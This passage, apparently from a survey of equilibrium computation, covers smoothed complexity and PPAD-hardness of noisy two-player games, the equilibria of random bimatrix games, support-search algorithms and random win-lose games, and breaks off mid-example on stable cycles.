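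An algorithm for noisy games can also find approximate equilibria of any game. If each payoff changes by at most ε/2, any equilibrium of the new game is an ε-equilibrium of the old one. Uniform noise between −ε/2 and ε/2 always stays within this limit. With normal noise of standard deviation σ, the largest of the $2n^2$ changes is typically about $\sqrt{\log n}$ times σ, so σ has to be smaller by that factor. If solving noisy games takes expected time $c\,n^{k_1}\sigma^{-k_2}$, then adding uniform noise with σ = ε/2 would give a randomised FPTAS that finds an ε-equilibrium of any game in expected time $c\,n^{k_1}(2/\varepsilon)^{k_2}$.

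Chen and colleagues used the same argument in reverse. Since finding an $n^{-c}$-equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every constant $c > 0$, no algorithm for two-player games, including Lemke–Howson, has polynomial smoothed complexity unless randomised algorithms can solve every PPAD problem in polynomial time. The theorem holds even if the noise shrinks very slowly as the game grows, because adding useless strategies to a hard game increases $n$ without changing the error. For example, the noise can have size $n^{-0.01}$, which is about 0.87 for a million strategies.

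The argument fails when the noise is constant in size. Quasi-polynomial time is enough to find an ε-equilibrium for constant ε, so finding one is very unlikely to be PPAD-hard. Chen and colleagues therefore conjectured that two-player games are solvable in polynomial time for every fixed σ, and suggested that a time bound of $n^{O((\log n)/\sigma^2)}$ might be easier to prove. Rubinstein's theorem later ruled out polynomial time under ETH for PPAD, but not quasi-polynomial time.

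### Noise of constant size does not help

*Smoothed Complexity of 2-player Nash Equilibria* (Boodaghians, Brakensiek and colleagues, 2020) refuted the conjecture under a weaker assumption. It proved that for some constant $\sigma > 0$ and any noise distribution on $[-\sigma,\sigma]$, finding an equilibrium of a perturbed game with original payoffs in $[-1,1]$ is PPAD-hard under randomised reductions. Such a reduction makes random choices while building the game and may fail with small probability. A polynomial-time algorithm for perturbed games would give randomised polynomial-time algorithms for all of PPAD. Under ETH for PPAD, the problem takes time $2^{n^c}$ for some constant $c>0$, which also rules out a quasi-polynomial algorithm.

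The proof cannot rely on the hardness of approximation. Every hard game has an easy one near it, because adding the same tiny number to all the row player's payoffs leaves the equilibria unchanged, and the digits of that number can encode an equilibrium. An approximation algorithm is allowed to solve whichever nearby game is easiest, but with random noise the algorithm must solve a nearby game chosen at random.

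The construction starts from a hard game $(P,Q)$ with $b$ strategies per player and makes $\ell$ copies of each strategy, so $n = b\ell$. If a player spreads probability evenly over $k$ copies, the independent noise in the opponent's payoffs shrinks by a factor of about $\sqrt k$, while the payoffs from $(P,Q)$ stay the same. But the noise also gives some copies higher payoffs than others, and the players might use only a few of the best ones. Such an equilibrium would give little information about $(P,Q)$, and a search over small supports would find it.

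To prevent this, Boodaghians and colleagues add a random zero-sum game $Z$:

$$A = P\otimes J + Z + N_A, \qquad B = Q\otimes J - Z + N_B .$$

Here $P\otimes J$ is the matrix $P$ with each entry repeated in an $\ell\times\ell$ block. Each entry of $Z$ is the sum of a random sign (−1 or 1 with equal probability) and a uniform random number from −1 to 1. Dividing by 3 keeps the payoffs before noise in $[-1,1]$.

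$Z$ alone rarely has a pure equilibrium, because a cell that is good for one player is bad for the other. A pure equilibrium must be the largest entry in its column and the smallest in its row. A given cell meets this condition with probability $((n-1)!)^2/(2n-1)!$, and there are $n^2$ cells, so a pure equilibrium exists with probability $(n!)^2/(2n-1)!$. For $n = 10$ that is about 1 in 9,200. If the two players' payoffs were independent, the expected number of pure equilibria would be 1 for every $n$.

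The same idea rules out all small supports, even after the noise. Suppose an equilibrium $(x,y)$ uses a set $S$ of rows and a set $T$ of columns, each with at most $n^{0.96}$ strategies. The payoffs inside $S\times T$ determine $x$ and $y$, so the payoffs of the unused strategies are independent of them. No unused row $i$ or unused column $j$ may be an improvement, which requires

$$x^{T}(A+B)\,y \ \ge\ (Ay)_i + (B^{T}x)_j .$$

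$Z$ cancels on the left, leaving only the payoffs from $(P,Q)$ and a small amount of noise, but it does not cancel on the right. Let $i$ be one of the unused copies of a row of $P$ that does at least as well against $y$ as $x$ does, and choose $j$ in the same way for $Q$. Each copy has its own random payoffs from $Z$, so some do unusually well by chance. If $y$ plays $k$ columns equally often, with $k$ well above $\log n$, a lucky row gains an amount of order $\sqrt{(\log n)/k}$. The noise on the left has the same order but is multiplied by σ. When σ is a small enough constant, one lucky row and one lucky column are enough to violate the inequality.

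Each strategy has $\ell = n^{0.99}$ copies, most of them unused, and a given copy is lucky with probability at least $n^{-0.01}$. For a given pair of small supports, the probability that the required lucky row or column is missing is therefore less than $e^{-n^{0.97}}$. There are at most $n^{2n^{0.96}}$ such pairs, so by a union bound, when $n$ is large, with high probability no equilibrium has small supports.

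In equilibrium, each player uses many strategies and also spreads the probability widely among them. The sum of the squared probabilities is at most $n^{-0.4}$ for each player, which is the value for uniform play over $n^{0.4}$ strategies. If $y$ instead put almost all its probability on a few strategies, the rows' payoffs from $Z$ against $y$ would differ widely. But some row of $P$ has at least $n^{0.95}$ copies in the support of $x$, and in equilibrium these copies must all earn the same total. Since they earn the same from $P$, their payoffs from $Z$ would also have to be equal, which is almost impossible for so many rows.

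Adding up each player's probabilities over the copies of each strategy turns an equilibrium of the large game into an approximate equilibrium of the hard game $(P,Q)$. Because the mixed strategies are spread out, $Z$ and the noise contribute at most about $n^{-0.2}\sqrt{\log n}$ to the payoffs that matter. If a player could gain $n^{-0.19}$ by deviating in $(P,Q)$, they could also gain in the large game by playing all copies of the better strategy equally often, so the combined strategies are an $n^{-0.19}$-equilibrium of $(P,Q)$. Since $b = n^{0.01}$, this is a $b^{-19}$-equilibrium, which is PPAD-hard to find.

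The repetition is so effective that the proof still works if $P$ and $Q$ are smaller than the noise by a polynomial factor.

### Noise makes a grid search faster

Noise does allow a better bound for exhaustive search. Attias, Dagan and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothed Analysis of Nash Equilibrium and Fixed Point Computation*, study games with $m$ players and $n$ strategies each. Their main example of noise is a random cost for each strategy, which the player pays whatever the others do. If each cost has probability density at most $M$, their algorithm finds an ε-equilibrium after an expected number of steps of at most

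$$\left(1+\left\lceil \log_2\frac{4m}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil\right)(CmM)^{mn}$$

for a constant $C$, where each step computes the payoffs of all strategies at one strategy profile. For fixed $m$ and $M$ this is $2^{O(n)}\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

The algorithm tries each of the at most $2^{mn}$ choices of supports. For each choice, it covers the possible mixed strategies with a coarse grid and tests each grid point. A point passes if, for each player, all strategies in the support earn nearly the same and no other strategy earns noticeably more. The algorithm discards the points that fail, replaces the others with nearby points on a grid twice as fine, and halves the tolerance for payoff differences. Payoffs change little between neighbouring points, so the points closest to an exact equilibrium always pass. After about $\log_2(4m/\varepsilon)$ rounds, every remaining point is an ε-equilibrium.

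In matching pennies, if the algorithm guesses that both players use both sides of the coin, 81 points pass in every round from the third on, even though the tenth grid has 1,050,625 points. Under the same guess, in a game where each player's two strategies always have payoffs 1 and $1-\delta$ with δ = 0.001, every point passes through the twelfth round, when the grid has almost 17 million. Random payoffs make such near-ties unlikely. If they widen the gap to 0.1, every point fails in the seventh round.

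In general, if the chosen supports leave $R$ probabilities free to vary, the number of grid points in round $t$ is roughly proportional to $2^{tR}$. To pass, a point must satisfy $R$ near-equalities with a tolerance proportional to $2^{-t}$, which happens with probability proportional to $2^{-tR}$. These cancel, so the expected number of points that pass does not grow from round to round.

Attias and colleagues compare their bound with the best worst-case bounds for a fixed number of players:

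| Method | Running time, up to smaller factors |
|---|---|
| General algorithms for polynomial equations and inequalities | $n^{O(n)}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Search over a fine grid | $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(n)}$ |
| Search over small supports | $2^{O((\log n)^2/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| Lipton and Markakis's algebraic algorithm of 2004 | $2^{O(n)}$ times a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Grid search with random costs (expected time) | $2^{O(n)}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |

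The gain over a plain grid search is large when ε is small, but that over Lipton and Markakis's algorithm is only a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For ε well above $(\log n)/\sqrt n$, searching small supports is faster. With two players, trying all pairs of supports finds an exact equilibrium in time $2^{O(n)}$, even without noise.

The bound is also weaker if independent noise is added to every payoff, as in the hardness theorems. A player who mixes over many strategies averages out much of this noise in the opponent's payoffs, so near-ties become more likely. $M$ then grows as $n^{(m-1)/2}$ in the bound, and the bound on expected time becomes $n^{O(n)}$, which is worse than trying all supports when there are two players.

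Adding a random cost of constant size to each strategy does not allow a polynomial-time algorithm either, unless randomised algorithms can solve every PPAD problem in polynomial time. Suppose each cost is uniform between 0 and σ, and every strategy of a hard game is copied many times. Each strategy then almost certainly has a copy with a cost close to zero, so the costs barely reduce what a player can gain by deviating. Given an approximate equilibrium of the noisy game, adding up the probabilities of each strategy's copies therefore produces an approximate equilibrium of the hard game that is almost as good.

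### Are real games easy because their payoffs are noisy?

These theorems show that, unless PPAD is easy, noise alone cannot explain why real games might be easy to solve, so an algorithm that is fast on real games must use some other property of them.

Even for the simplex method, noise is a doubtful explanation of good performance in practice. Bach, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, point out that fewer than 0.1% of the entries in most practical linear programs are nonzero, while smoothed analysis adds noise to all of them. If noise is added only to the nonzero entries, a standard version of the method can still take exponentially many steps. Smoothed analysis also gives better guarantees when there is more noise, whereas users of linear programming software get better performance from more precise data.

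Independent noise can also destroy relationships between a problem's numbers. In one practical linear program that Bach and colleagues discuss, independent random changes of 0.1% to the entries of a constraint make the original solution violate it by 150% on average. Payoffs in games are often related too. In the public goods game, every payoff depends on the 75 cents each player gets back per dollar, so an error in that number shifts all the payoffs together.

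The hardness theorems concern games that an adversary has designed, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they do not show that real games are difficult. The games constructed for constant noise are also enormous. Since $n = b^{100}$, a hard game with ten strategies per player becomes one with $10^{100}$. Smaller constructions may exist, but this one does not apply to perturbed games small enough to write down.

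## Two-player games with random payoffs

In a *random game*, all $2n^2$ payoffs are independent draws from one continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. This differs from the noisy games of Boodaghians and colleagues, where an adversary chooses the mean of each payoff.

### Pure equilibria

A pair of pure strategies $(i,j)$ is an equilibrium when $A_{ij}$ is the largest entry in column $j$ of $A$ and $B_{ij}$ is the largest entry in row $i$ of $B$. Each condition holds with probability $1/n$, and the two are independent because they concern different matrices. Each of the $n^2$ cells is therefore an equilibrium with probability $1/n^2$, so the expected number of pure equilibria is exactly 1, for every $n$ and every continuous distribution.

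An average of 1 does not settle how often there are none. Two pure equilibria cannot share a row or a column, since each row of $B$ and each column of $A$ has only one largest entry. Take $k$ cells in different rows and different columns. Their conditions concern $k$ different columns of $A$ and $k$ different rows of $B$, so all of them hold together with probability $n^{-2k}$. There are $[n(n-1)\cdots(n-k+1)]^2/k!$ such sets of cells. If $X$ is the number of pure equilibria, the expected number of sets of $k$ equilibria is

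$$\mathbb{E}\binom{X}{k} = \frac{1}{k!}\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\left(1-\frac{i}{n}\right)^2 ,$$

which tends to $1/k!$ as $n$ grows. By inclusion–exclusion,

$$\Pr(X=0) = \sum_{k=0}^{n} (-1)^k\, \mathbb{E}\binom{X}{k} \;\longrightarrow\; \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{(-1)^k}{k!} = \frac1e \approx 0.368 .$$

The probability is 1/8 for $n=2$ and already 0.328 for $n=10$. In the limit, $X$ has a Poisson distribution with mean 1.

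The count changes a great deal if the two players' payoffs are related. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, collect the known results:

| Relation between the payoffs | Expected number of pure equilibria | For $n=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Identical ($B=A$) | $n^2/(2n-1)$ | 5.3 |
| Symmetric game ($B=A^{T}$) | $2-1/n$ | 1.9 |
| Independent | 1 | 1 |
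| Zero-sum ($B=-A$) | $(n!)^2/(2n-1)!$ | 0.0001 |

With identical payoffs, a cell is a pure equilibrium if its payoff is the largest of the $2n-1$ entries in its row and column. In a symmetric game, the two players' best-response conditions are the same for a diagonal cell, so each of the $n$ diagonal cells is an equilibrium with probability $1/n$. The other $n(n-1)$ cells add $1-1/n$ to the expected number of equilibria.

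A computer can find any pure equilibrium by checking every cell, which takes about $n^2$ steps. Players who take turns switching to a best response rarely reach one, even when one exists. After on the order of $\sqrt n$ moves, they return to an earlier strategy and then repeat the same cycle forever. A pure equilibrium is a cycle of two strategies, one for each player, and each move closes such a cycle with probability $1/n$. The players therefore reach a pure equilibrium with probability about $\sqrt{\pi/n}$, or 6% for $n=1{,}000$.

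### Mixing two strategies

Bárány and colleagues proved in 2005 that a game with normally or uniformly distributed payoffs has an equilibrium in which each player mixes exactly two strategies, with probability tending to 1 as the number of strategies grows. The proof restates the equilibrium conditions as geometric conditions on random points.

Suppose the row player mixes rows 1 and 2. Plot each column as a point in the plane whose coordinates are the column player's payoffs against row 1 and against row 2. In a game with five strategies each, the points might be:

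| Column player's payoff | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| against row 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| against row 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If the row player chooses row 1 with probability $p$, a column earns $p$ times its first coordinate plus $1-p$ times its second. The best response is the point farthest in the direction $(p,1-p)$. As $p$ falls from 1 to 0, the best response changes from column 1 to column 2 at $p=2/3$, and from column 2 to column 3 at $p=3/8$. These three points are the corners of the cloud's upper-right boundary, the path a string stretched around all the points would follow on that side. Column 4 is worse than column 2 against both rows. No single column is better than column 5 against both rows, but column 5 lies below the line from column 2 to column 3, so it is never a best response.

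The column player can mix two columns in equilibrium only if both are best responses. Columns 1 and 2 are both best responses when $p=2/3$, and columns 2 and 3 are when $p=3/8$. These pairs correspond to the two edges of the boundary. Columns 1 and 3 are never both best responses.

Now suppose the column player mixes columns 1 and 2, and plot the rows in the same way:

| Row player's payoff | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Row 4 | Row 5 |
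|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| against column 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| against column 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

If the column player chooses columns 1 and 2 with probability 1/2 each, rows 1 and 2 both earn 0.6 and every other row earns at most 0.55, so rows 1 and 2 form an edge of this cloud's boundary. The game thus has an equilibrium in which the column player mixes this way and the row player chooses rows 1 and 2 with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. In general, two rows and two columns support an equilibrium exactly when the columns form an edge of the boundary of the cloud for those rows and the rows form an edge of the boundary of the cloud for those columns.

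With $d$ strategies per player, the points lie in $d$ dimensions and the edges become flat faces with $d$ corners. A face can correspond to an equilibrium only if the direction perpendicular to it has no negative coordinates, because those coordinates, rescaled to sum to 1, are the opponent's probabilities. In a random game, both players use the same number of strategies at equilibrium with probability 1, because faces with more than $d$ corners have probability zero.

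### Counting equilibria with small supports

For a cloud of $n$ random points in $d$ dimensions, let $N_d$ be the expected number of faces that count. By symmetry, every set of $d$ columns is equally likely to form one, so a given set does so with probability $N_d/\binom nd$. The same holds for a given set of rows in the other player's cloud, and the two events are independent because $A$ and $B$ are. There are $\binom nd^2$ pairs of sets, so the expected number of equilibria with $d$ strategies per player is

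$$\binom nd^2\left(\frac{N_d}{\binom nd}\right)^2 = N_d^2 .$$

For $d=1$ the points lie on a line and only the largest counts, so the expected number of pure equilibria is one. For $d=2$ the number of edges grows slowly with $n$. With uniform payoffs the points fill a square, and the boundary runs close to its upper-right corner. About $\log_2 n$ rectangles of area $1/n$ have one vertex at this corner and sides that are powers of 1/2. They range from tall and thin to short and wide, and each contains one point on average. The boundary therefore has on the order of $\log n$ edges, and the game has on the order of $(\log n)^2$ equilibria with two strategies per player. A cloud of normally distributed points is round and has fewer points near its boundary. It has on the order of $\sqrt{\log n}$ edges on its upper-right side, which gives on the order of $\log n$ equilibria.

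For normal payoffs, Andrew McLennan and Johannes Berg found an exact formula for every $d$. In a simplified form it is

$$N_d = \binom nd\; 2^{1-d}\;\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{Z}{\sqrt d}\right)^{n-d}\right],$$

where $Z$ has a standard normal distribution and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that $Z$ is at most $z$. The factor $2^{1-d}$ is the chance that some genuine mix of $d$ given columns makes $d$ given rows equally good. Changing the sign of every payoff in one column does not affect the distribution of the payoffs, but it changes the sign of that column's weight in the solution. All $2^d$ patterns of signs are thus equally likely. Only two of them, all positive and all negative, become probabilities after rescaling. The expectation is the chance that none of the $n-d$ unused rows earns more than the rows in use.

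By this formula, the expected number of equilibria in which each player mixes two strategies is about 5 for $n=100$, 8 for $n=1{,}000$ and 19 for $n=1{,}000{,}000$.

### From the average to a typical game

An average of 8 could still mean that most games have no such equilibrium and a few have hundreds. To exclude this, Bárány and colleagues bounded the variance. If $X$ is the number of equilibria with $d$ strategies per player and $\mu = N_d^2$ is its mean, Chebyshev's inequality gives

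$$\Pr(X=0) \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mu^2} \;\le\; \frac1\mu + \frac{\Delta}{\mu^2} .$$

Here Δ is the sum of the probabilities that both supports in a pair carry an equilibrium, taken over all ordered pairs of different supports that share a row or a column. Supports that share neither are independent, so those pairs do not contribute.

Suppose two supports share $s$ rows and $t$ columns. If one of them carries an equilibrium, the shared strategies already lie on the boundaries of their clouds, so the other is more likely to carry one too. Let $N_s$ be the expected number of sets of $s$ points that lie together on a face that counts. Bárány and colleagues showed that the probability rises by a factor of at most about $\binom ns\binom nt/(N_sN_t)$. But only about one in $\binom ns\binom nt$ pairs of supports overlaps in this way, so the two effects nearly cancel and leave $1/(N_sN_t)$.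 Supports that share only rows or only columns add a term of order $1/n$. Altogether,

$$\Pr(X=0) \;\le\; f(d)\left(\frac1n + \frac{1}{N_1^2}\right),$$

where $N_1$ is the expected number of corners on the relevant part of the boundary and $f$ depends only on $d$. For $d=2$, the probability that no equilibrium has two strategies per player is therefore at most of order $1/\log n$ for normal payoffs and $1/(\log n)^2$ for uniform ones. Larger supports improve the bound. With three strategies per player and normal payoffs, it is of order $1/(\log n)^2$.

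The algorithm looks for pure equilibria, then for equilibria with two strategies per player, then three, and so on until it finds one. Its answer is always correct, but its running time depends on the payoffs drawn. To find equilibria with two strategies per player, it computes the boundary of the cloud for each pair of rows and each pair of columns, then looks for a pair of rows and a pair of columns that appear on each other's boundaries. Finding the boundary of $n$ points in the plane takes time $O(n\log h)$, where $h$ is the number of corners. Since $h$ is typically a power of $\log n$, the total time is $O(n^3\log\log n)$ with high probability. For $n=1{,}000$, the algorithm processes about a million clouds of 1,000 points each, instead of trying all of the roughly $n^4/4$, or 250 billion, pairs of supports.

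The guarantee improves very slowly as games grow. The quantity $1/\ln n$ is 0.14 for a thousand strategies, 0.07 for a million, and below 0.01 only when $n$ exceeds $10^{43}$. The theorem also leaves the constant $f(2)$ unspecified, so it gives no numerical bound for a game of any particular size. The true failure probability may be far smaller, and Bárány and colleagues asked whether one can prove a better bound.

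A better bound on the failure probability would matter for the average running time. Collevecchio, Lugosi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* that when no equilibrium has small supports, the algorithm falls back on a method that may take exponential time, so a failure probability of order $1/\log n$ is far too large to give a polynomial average.

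### Exponentially many equilibria

Adding McLennan and Berg's counts over all $d$ gives the expected total number of equilibria, which grows exponentially. Roberts, in *Nash equilibria of Cauchy-random zero-sum and coordination matrix games*, calculates that a 100×100 game with independent normal payoffs has about $3\times10^{11}$ equilibria on average, and that each added strategy per player multiplies the total by roughly 1.33. This average is still far below the maximum, since Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel (2026), in *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games*, recall a construction with about $2.41^n$ equilibria. In large random games, nearly all equilibria use close to 31.6% of each player's strategies.

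The large number of equilibria does not explain why random games are easy, since almost all of them are impossible to guess. For $n=100$, a randomly chosen pair of supports carries an equilibrium with these probabilities:

| Strategies per player | Expected number of equilibria | Chance for a random pair of supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 in 5 million |
| 32 | $2.5\times10^{10}$ | about 1 in $10^{42}$ |

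Equilibria with small supports make up a negligible share of the total, but there are so few small supports that a search through them soon finds an equilibrium.

### Approximate equilibria take almost no work

In large random games, the players are close to equilibrium if both ignore the payoffs and choose uniformly among their strategies. Suppose the payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and have mean $m$, and the column player chooses uniformly. Each row then earns the average of $n$ independent payoffs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a given row earns more than $m+\sqrt{(\ln n)/n}$ with probability at most $1/n^2$, so with probability at least $1-1/n$ no row does. The row player's own uniform mixture earns the average of all $n^2$ payoffs in $A$, which is very close to $m$. The same reasoning applies to the column player. Uniform play by both is therefore an ε-equilibrium with ε only slightly above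 $\sqrt{(\ln n)/n}$, which is 0.083 for a thousand strategies and 0.030 for ten thousand. The argument still holds if the payoffs have different distributions with the same mean, and if the two players' payoffs in a cell are related in any way.

Pure approximate equilibria are also common when the payoffs are independent. If payoffs are uniform on $[0,1]$, a cell gives both players at least $1-\varepsilon$ with probability $\varepsilon^2$, in which case neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating. Sampling cells at random therefore finds such a cell after about $1/\varepsilon^2$ attempts, however large the game. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 10,000 of the million cells in a 1,000×1,000 game.

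Such a game has about 100 of these cells, nearly all in different rows. Any mixed strategy must give at least one of those rows a probability of about 1% or less, so every exact equilibrium is at a distance of about 0.99 from some 0.01-equilibrium. Large random games therefore violate the strong form of approximation stability almost completely, and their equilibria are easy to find for a different reason than those of stable games.

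### Small supports in structured games

Few real games have independent random payoffs, so *Simple Search Methods For Finding A Nash Equilibrium* (Porter, Nudelman and Shoham, 2005) tested whether searching small supports first also works in games with more structure. The tests used 24 families of games from GAMUT, a program that generates many kinds of games from the research literature. These included models of price competition between firms, location games, wars of attrition, the traveller's dilemma, and games in which players interact only with their neighbours on a network.

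Their algorithm tries pairs of supports of equal size before pairs of unequal size, and small supports before large ones. After choosing a set of rows, it discards every column that does worse than some other column against all of those rows, since no such column can be in the support. If one of the chosen rows then does worse than another row against all the remaining columns, it abandons the set. Otherwise it goes through the sets of the required size drawn from the remaining columns, skips those against which a chosen row does worse than another row throughout, and checks each of the others with a linear program. This pruning works best when supports are small, because a column then has to do worse against only a few rows to be discarded.

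Porter and colleagues drew 100 games with 300 strategies per player from each family and stopped any run that reached 30 minutes. The support search had a shorter median time than the Lemke–Howson algorithm in every family. It solved many more games in several families and fewer only in the location games, where the difference was six. On games with independent uniform payoffs, it solved every instance with up to 1,000 strategies, while Lemke–Howson solved none with more than 600 and ran out of time on some with 100. The two programs used different linear algebra software, which favoured the support search, but Porter and colleagues judged that this could not explain so large a gap.

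These results show that equilibria with small supports are common well beyond games with independent payoffs, but much of the search's success comes from its first step. In many of the families, more than half of the games have a pure equilibrium, which the search finds almost at once. Porter and colleagues accept that their results reflect the kinds of games researchers like to study as much as the quality of the algorithm. Still, the search also did well in some families where many games have no pure equilibrium. Lemke–Howson is not designed to find small supports, but the equilibria it found used on average at most about ten of each player's 300 strategies.

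### When one player's gain tends to be the other's loss

The search fails when the players' interests conflict. In one group of GAMUT families, the two payoffs in each cell are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$, so that $\rho=1$ gives identical payoffs, $\rho=0$ independent ones and $\rho=-1$ a zero-sum game. The support search and Lemke–Howson both did well with $\rho=0.9$, but neither solved any game in 30 minutes with $\rho=-0.9$. Games abruptly became hard for the support search between correlations of 0 and −0.3, and for Lemke–Howson at correlations about 0.3 higher. Porter and colleagues found that as the correlation falls, there are fewer equilibria, and the remaining ones tend to use about half of the strategies, which is the support size with the most supports to try.

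Pure equilibria disappear for a reason that a short calculation makes clear. To be the largest of $n$ normal payoffs, an entry usually has to be about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations above the mean. Two normal variables with correlation $\rho$ both exceed a high level $t$ with probability of about $e^{-t^2/(1+\rho)}$, which is $n^{-2/(1+\rho)}$ at this level. Multiplying by the $n^2$ cells gives an expected number of pure equilibria of about

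$$n^{2\rho/(1+\rho)},$$

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Berg and Weigt, in *Entropy and typical properties of Nash equilibria in two-player games*, derived this exponent. At $\rho=0$ it is zero, and the expected number is 1. At $\rho=-0.3$ it is about −0.86, so the number falls about sevenfold each time $n$ grows tenfold, and at $\rho=-0.9$ it is −18. Berg and Weigt also estimated the total number of equilibria with methods from statistical physics. It rises from one in a zero-sum game to about $e^{0.36n}$ when the payoffs are identical, while the share of strategies that a typical equilibrium uses falls.

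At $\rho=-1$ a linear program still solves the game. The hard cases in these experiments are games of strong but incomplete conflict, which have too few equilibria with small supports for a support search and payoffs that do not quite sum to zero. Only exact equilibria are hard to find there, because uniform play remains an approximate equilibrium at every correlation. With 300 strategies, neither player can typically gain more than 0.2 standard deviations of the payoffs by deviating from it.

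Many applications involve conflict, as in a *security game*, where a defender assigns patrols to protect targets and an attacker chooses which to attack. Krever, Černý and colleagues (2025), in *GUARD*, argue that random games are poor tests for algorithms meant for such problems. They consider a leader who commits to a strategy in advance, as a defender does, and a follower who responds to it. If the payoffs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the follower's best reply to each row gives the leader an independent random payoff. A leader with $n$ strategies can choose the row where that payoff is highest and earn $n/(n+1)$ on average, or 0.997 with 300 strategies, so the follower barely reduces the leader's payoff below the maximum of 1.

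Krever and colleagues built more realistic games from public data, including tracked elephant movements in a national park in Cameroon and the locations of power, medical and police facilities around New York City. When they kept the real maps but assigned the target values at random, the games again had unrealistically simple solutions.

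## Random games with payoffs zero and one

Searching small supports first is fast on almost every large random game with normal or uniform payoffs, but the average running time also includes the rare games where that search fails. Bárány and colleagues asked whether their algorithm takes polynomial time on average, and for twenty years nobody answered this for any natural kind of random game. In 2025 Collevecchio and colleagues gave an algorithm for nearly all random games in which every payoff is 0 or 1.

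### Why "almost always" is not enough

If a quick search fails with probability $f$ and the algorithm then runs a fallback that takes $T$ steps, the fallback adds $fT$ to the average running time. The best general fallback that Collevecchio and colleagues cite is the Lemke–Howson algorithm, which takes at most about $2.598^n$ steps. The average is therefore guaranteed to be polynomial only if $f$ is at most about $2.598^{-n}$, which is about $10^{-41}$ for $n=100$. For normal payoffs, Bárány and colleagues prove only a bound of order $1/\log n$ on the failure probability.

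Trying larger supports before the fallback does not close the gap. Each extra strategy per player multiplies the number of support pairs by about $n^2$. For normal payoffs, it divides the bound on the failure probability by only about $\log n$, and the bound never falls below order $1/n$.

### A search with a fallback

In a random $n \times n$ win-lose game, each of the $2n^2$ payoffs is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently. The probability $p$ may depend on $n$, and each row of either matrix contains $np$ ones on average. Abbott, Kane and Valiant proved in 2005 that, in the worst case, win-lose games are as hard to solve as general two-player games.

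The algorithm of Collevecchio and colleagues has three steps, and its parameter $\ell$ depends on $p$:

1. Check every cell for a pure equilibrium.
2. If there is none, search for an equilibrium in which each player uses $\ell$ strategies.
3. If that fails too, run Lemke–Howson.

The answer is always correct, and the expected running time is at most

$$O(n^2) \;+\; O\!\left(\binom n\ell^{2}\mathrm{poly}(n)\right)\Pr(\text{step 1 fails}) \;+\; O(2.598^n)\,\Pr(\text{step 2 finds nothing}).$$

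Most of the work is showing that the last probability is small enough to cancel $2.598^n$. When it is, the whole algorithm takes $O(n^2)$ steps on average, about as long as reading the payoffs.

### When pure equilibria are enough

A cell that pays both players 1 is always an equilibrium, because no one can earn more. Each cell has this property with probability $p^2$, so the chance that no cell has it is

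$$(1-p^2)^{n^2} \le e^{-p^2n^2}.$$

This is at most $2.598^{-n}$ when $p^2 n \ge \ln 2.598 \approx 0.955$, or $p \ge 0.977/\sqrt n$. With $n = 10{,}000$ strategies, $p$ must be at least about 1%. If fair coin flips decide the payoffs, both players get 1 in a quarter of the cells on average.

Very small values of $p$ are also easy. If row $i$ of $B$ contains only zeros, the column player earns nothing against row $i$ whatever they do. If column $j$ of $A$ contains only zeros, the same holds for the row player against column $j$. The pair $(i,j)$ is then an equilibrium in which both earn 0. A given row of $B$ is all zeros with probability $(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$, so the chance that every row contains a one is about

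$$\left(1-e^{-np}\right)^n \le (np)^n ,$$

and the same bound applies to the columns of $A$. The algorithm therefore succeeds often enough when $np \le 1/2.598 \approx 0.385$. The last inequality gives something away, and requiring $1-e^{-np}\le 0.385$ directly would allow $np$ up to about 0.486.

Between these two ranges a pure equilibrium still exists almost always, but that isn't enough for the proof. Take $n=1{,}000$ and $p=n^{-3/4}\approx 0.0056$. On average about 32 cells pay both players 1, and the chance that there are none is about one in 50 trillion. Multiplying that chance by the Lemke–Howson bound for this size, about $10^{415}$ steps, still gives about $10^{401}$. The algorithm therefore needs a second kind of equilibrium that is very unlikely to be missing.

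### Stable cycles

Such equilibria are easier to see in a graph with one vertex for each row and one for each column. The graph has an arrow from row $i$ to column $j$ if $B_{ij}=1$, and from column $j$ to row $i$ if $A_{ij}=1$. Each arrow points to a strategy that wins against the one it comes from. A cell where both players get 1 corresponds to two arrows in opposite directions, which form a cycle of length 2.

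Longer cycles alternate between rows and columns, so a cycle of length $2\ell$ passes through $\ell$ rows and $\ell$ columns. Collevecchio and colleagues call a cycle *stable* if no vertex outside it receives arrows from two or more of its vertices. This sense of "stable" is unrelated to small changes in payoffs.

Every stable cycle gives an equilibrium. By Nash's theorem, the game restricted to the cycle's rows and columns has an equilibrium $(x,y)$. An outside row wins against at most one column $c$ of the cycle, so it earns at most $y_c$, the probability of that column. The cycle's arrow out of $c$ leads to a row that also wins against $c$ and so earns at least $y_c$. Since $x$ is a best response within the restricted game, it also earns at least $y_c$, and therefore at least as much as the outside row. The same argument applies to outside columns, so $(x,y)$ is an equilibrium of the whole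 game.

Here is an example with a cycle of length 4:

| Row player's payoff, column player's payoff | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Row 2 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Row 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

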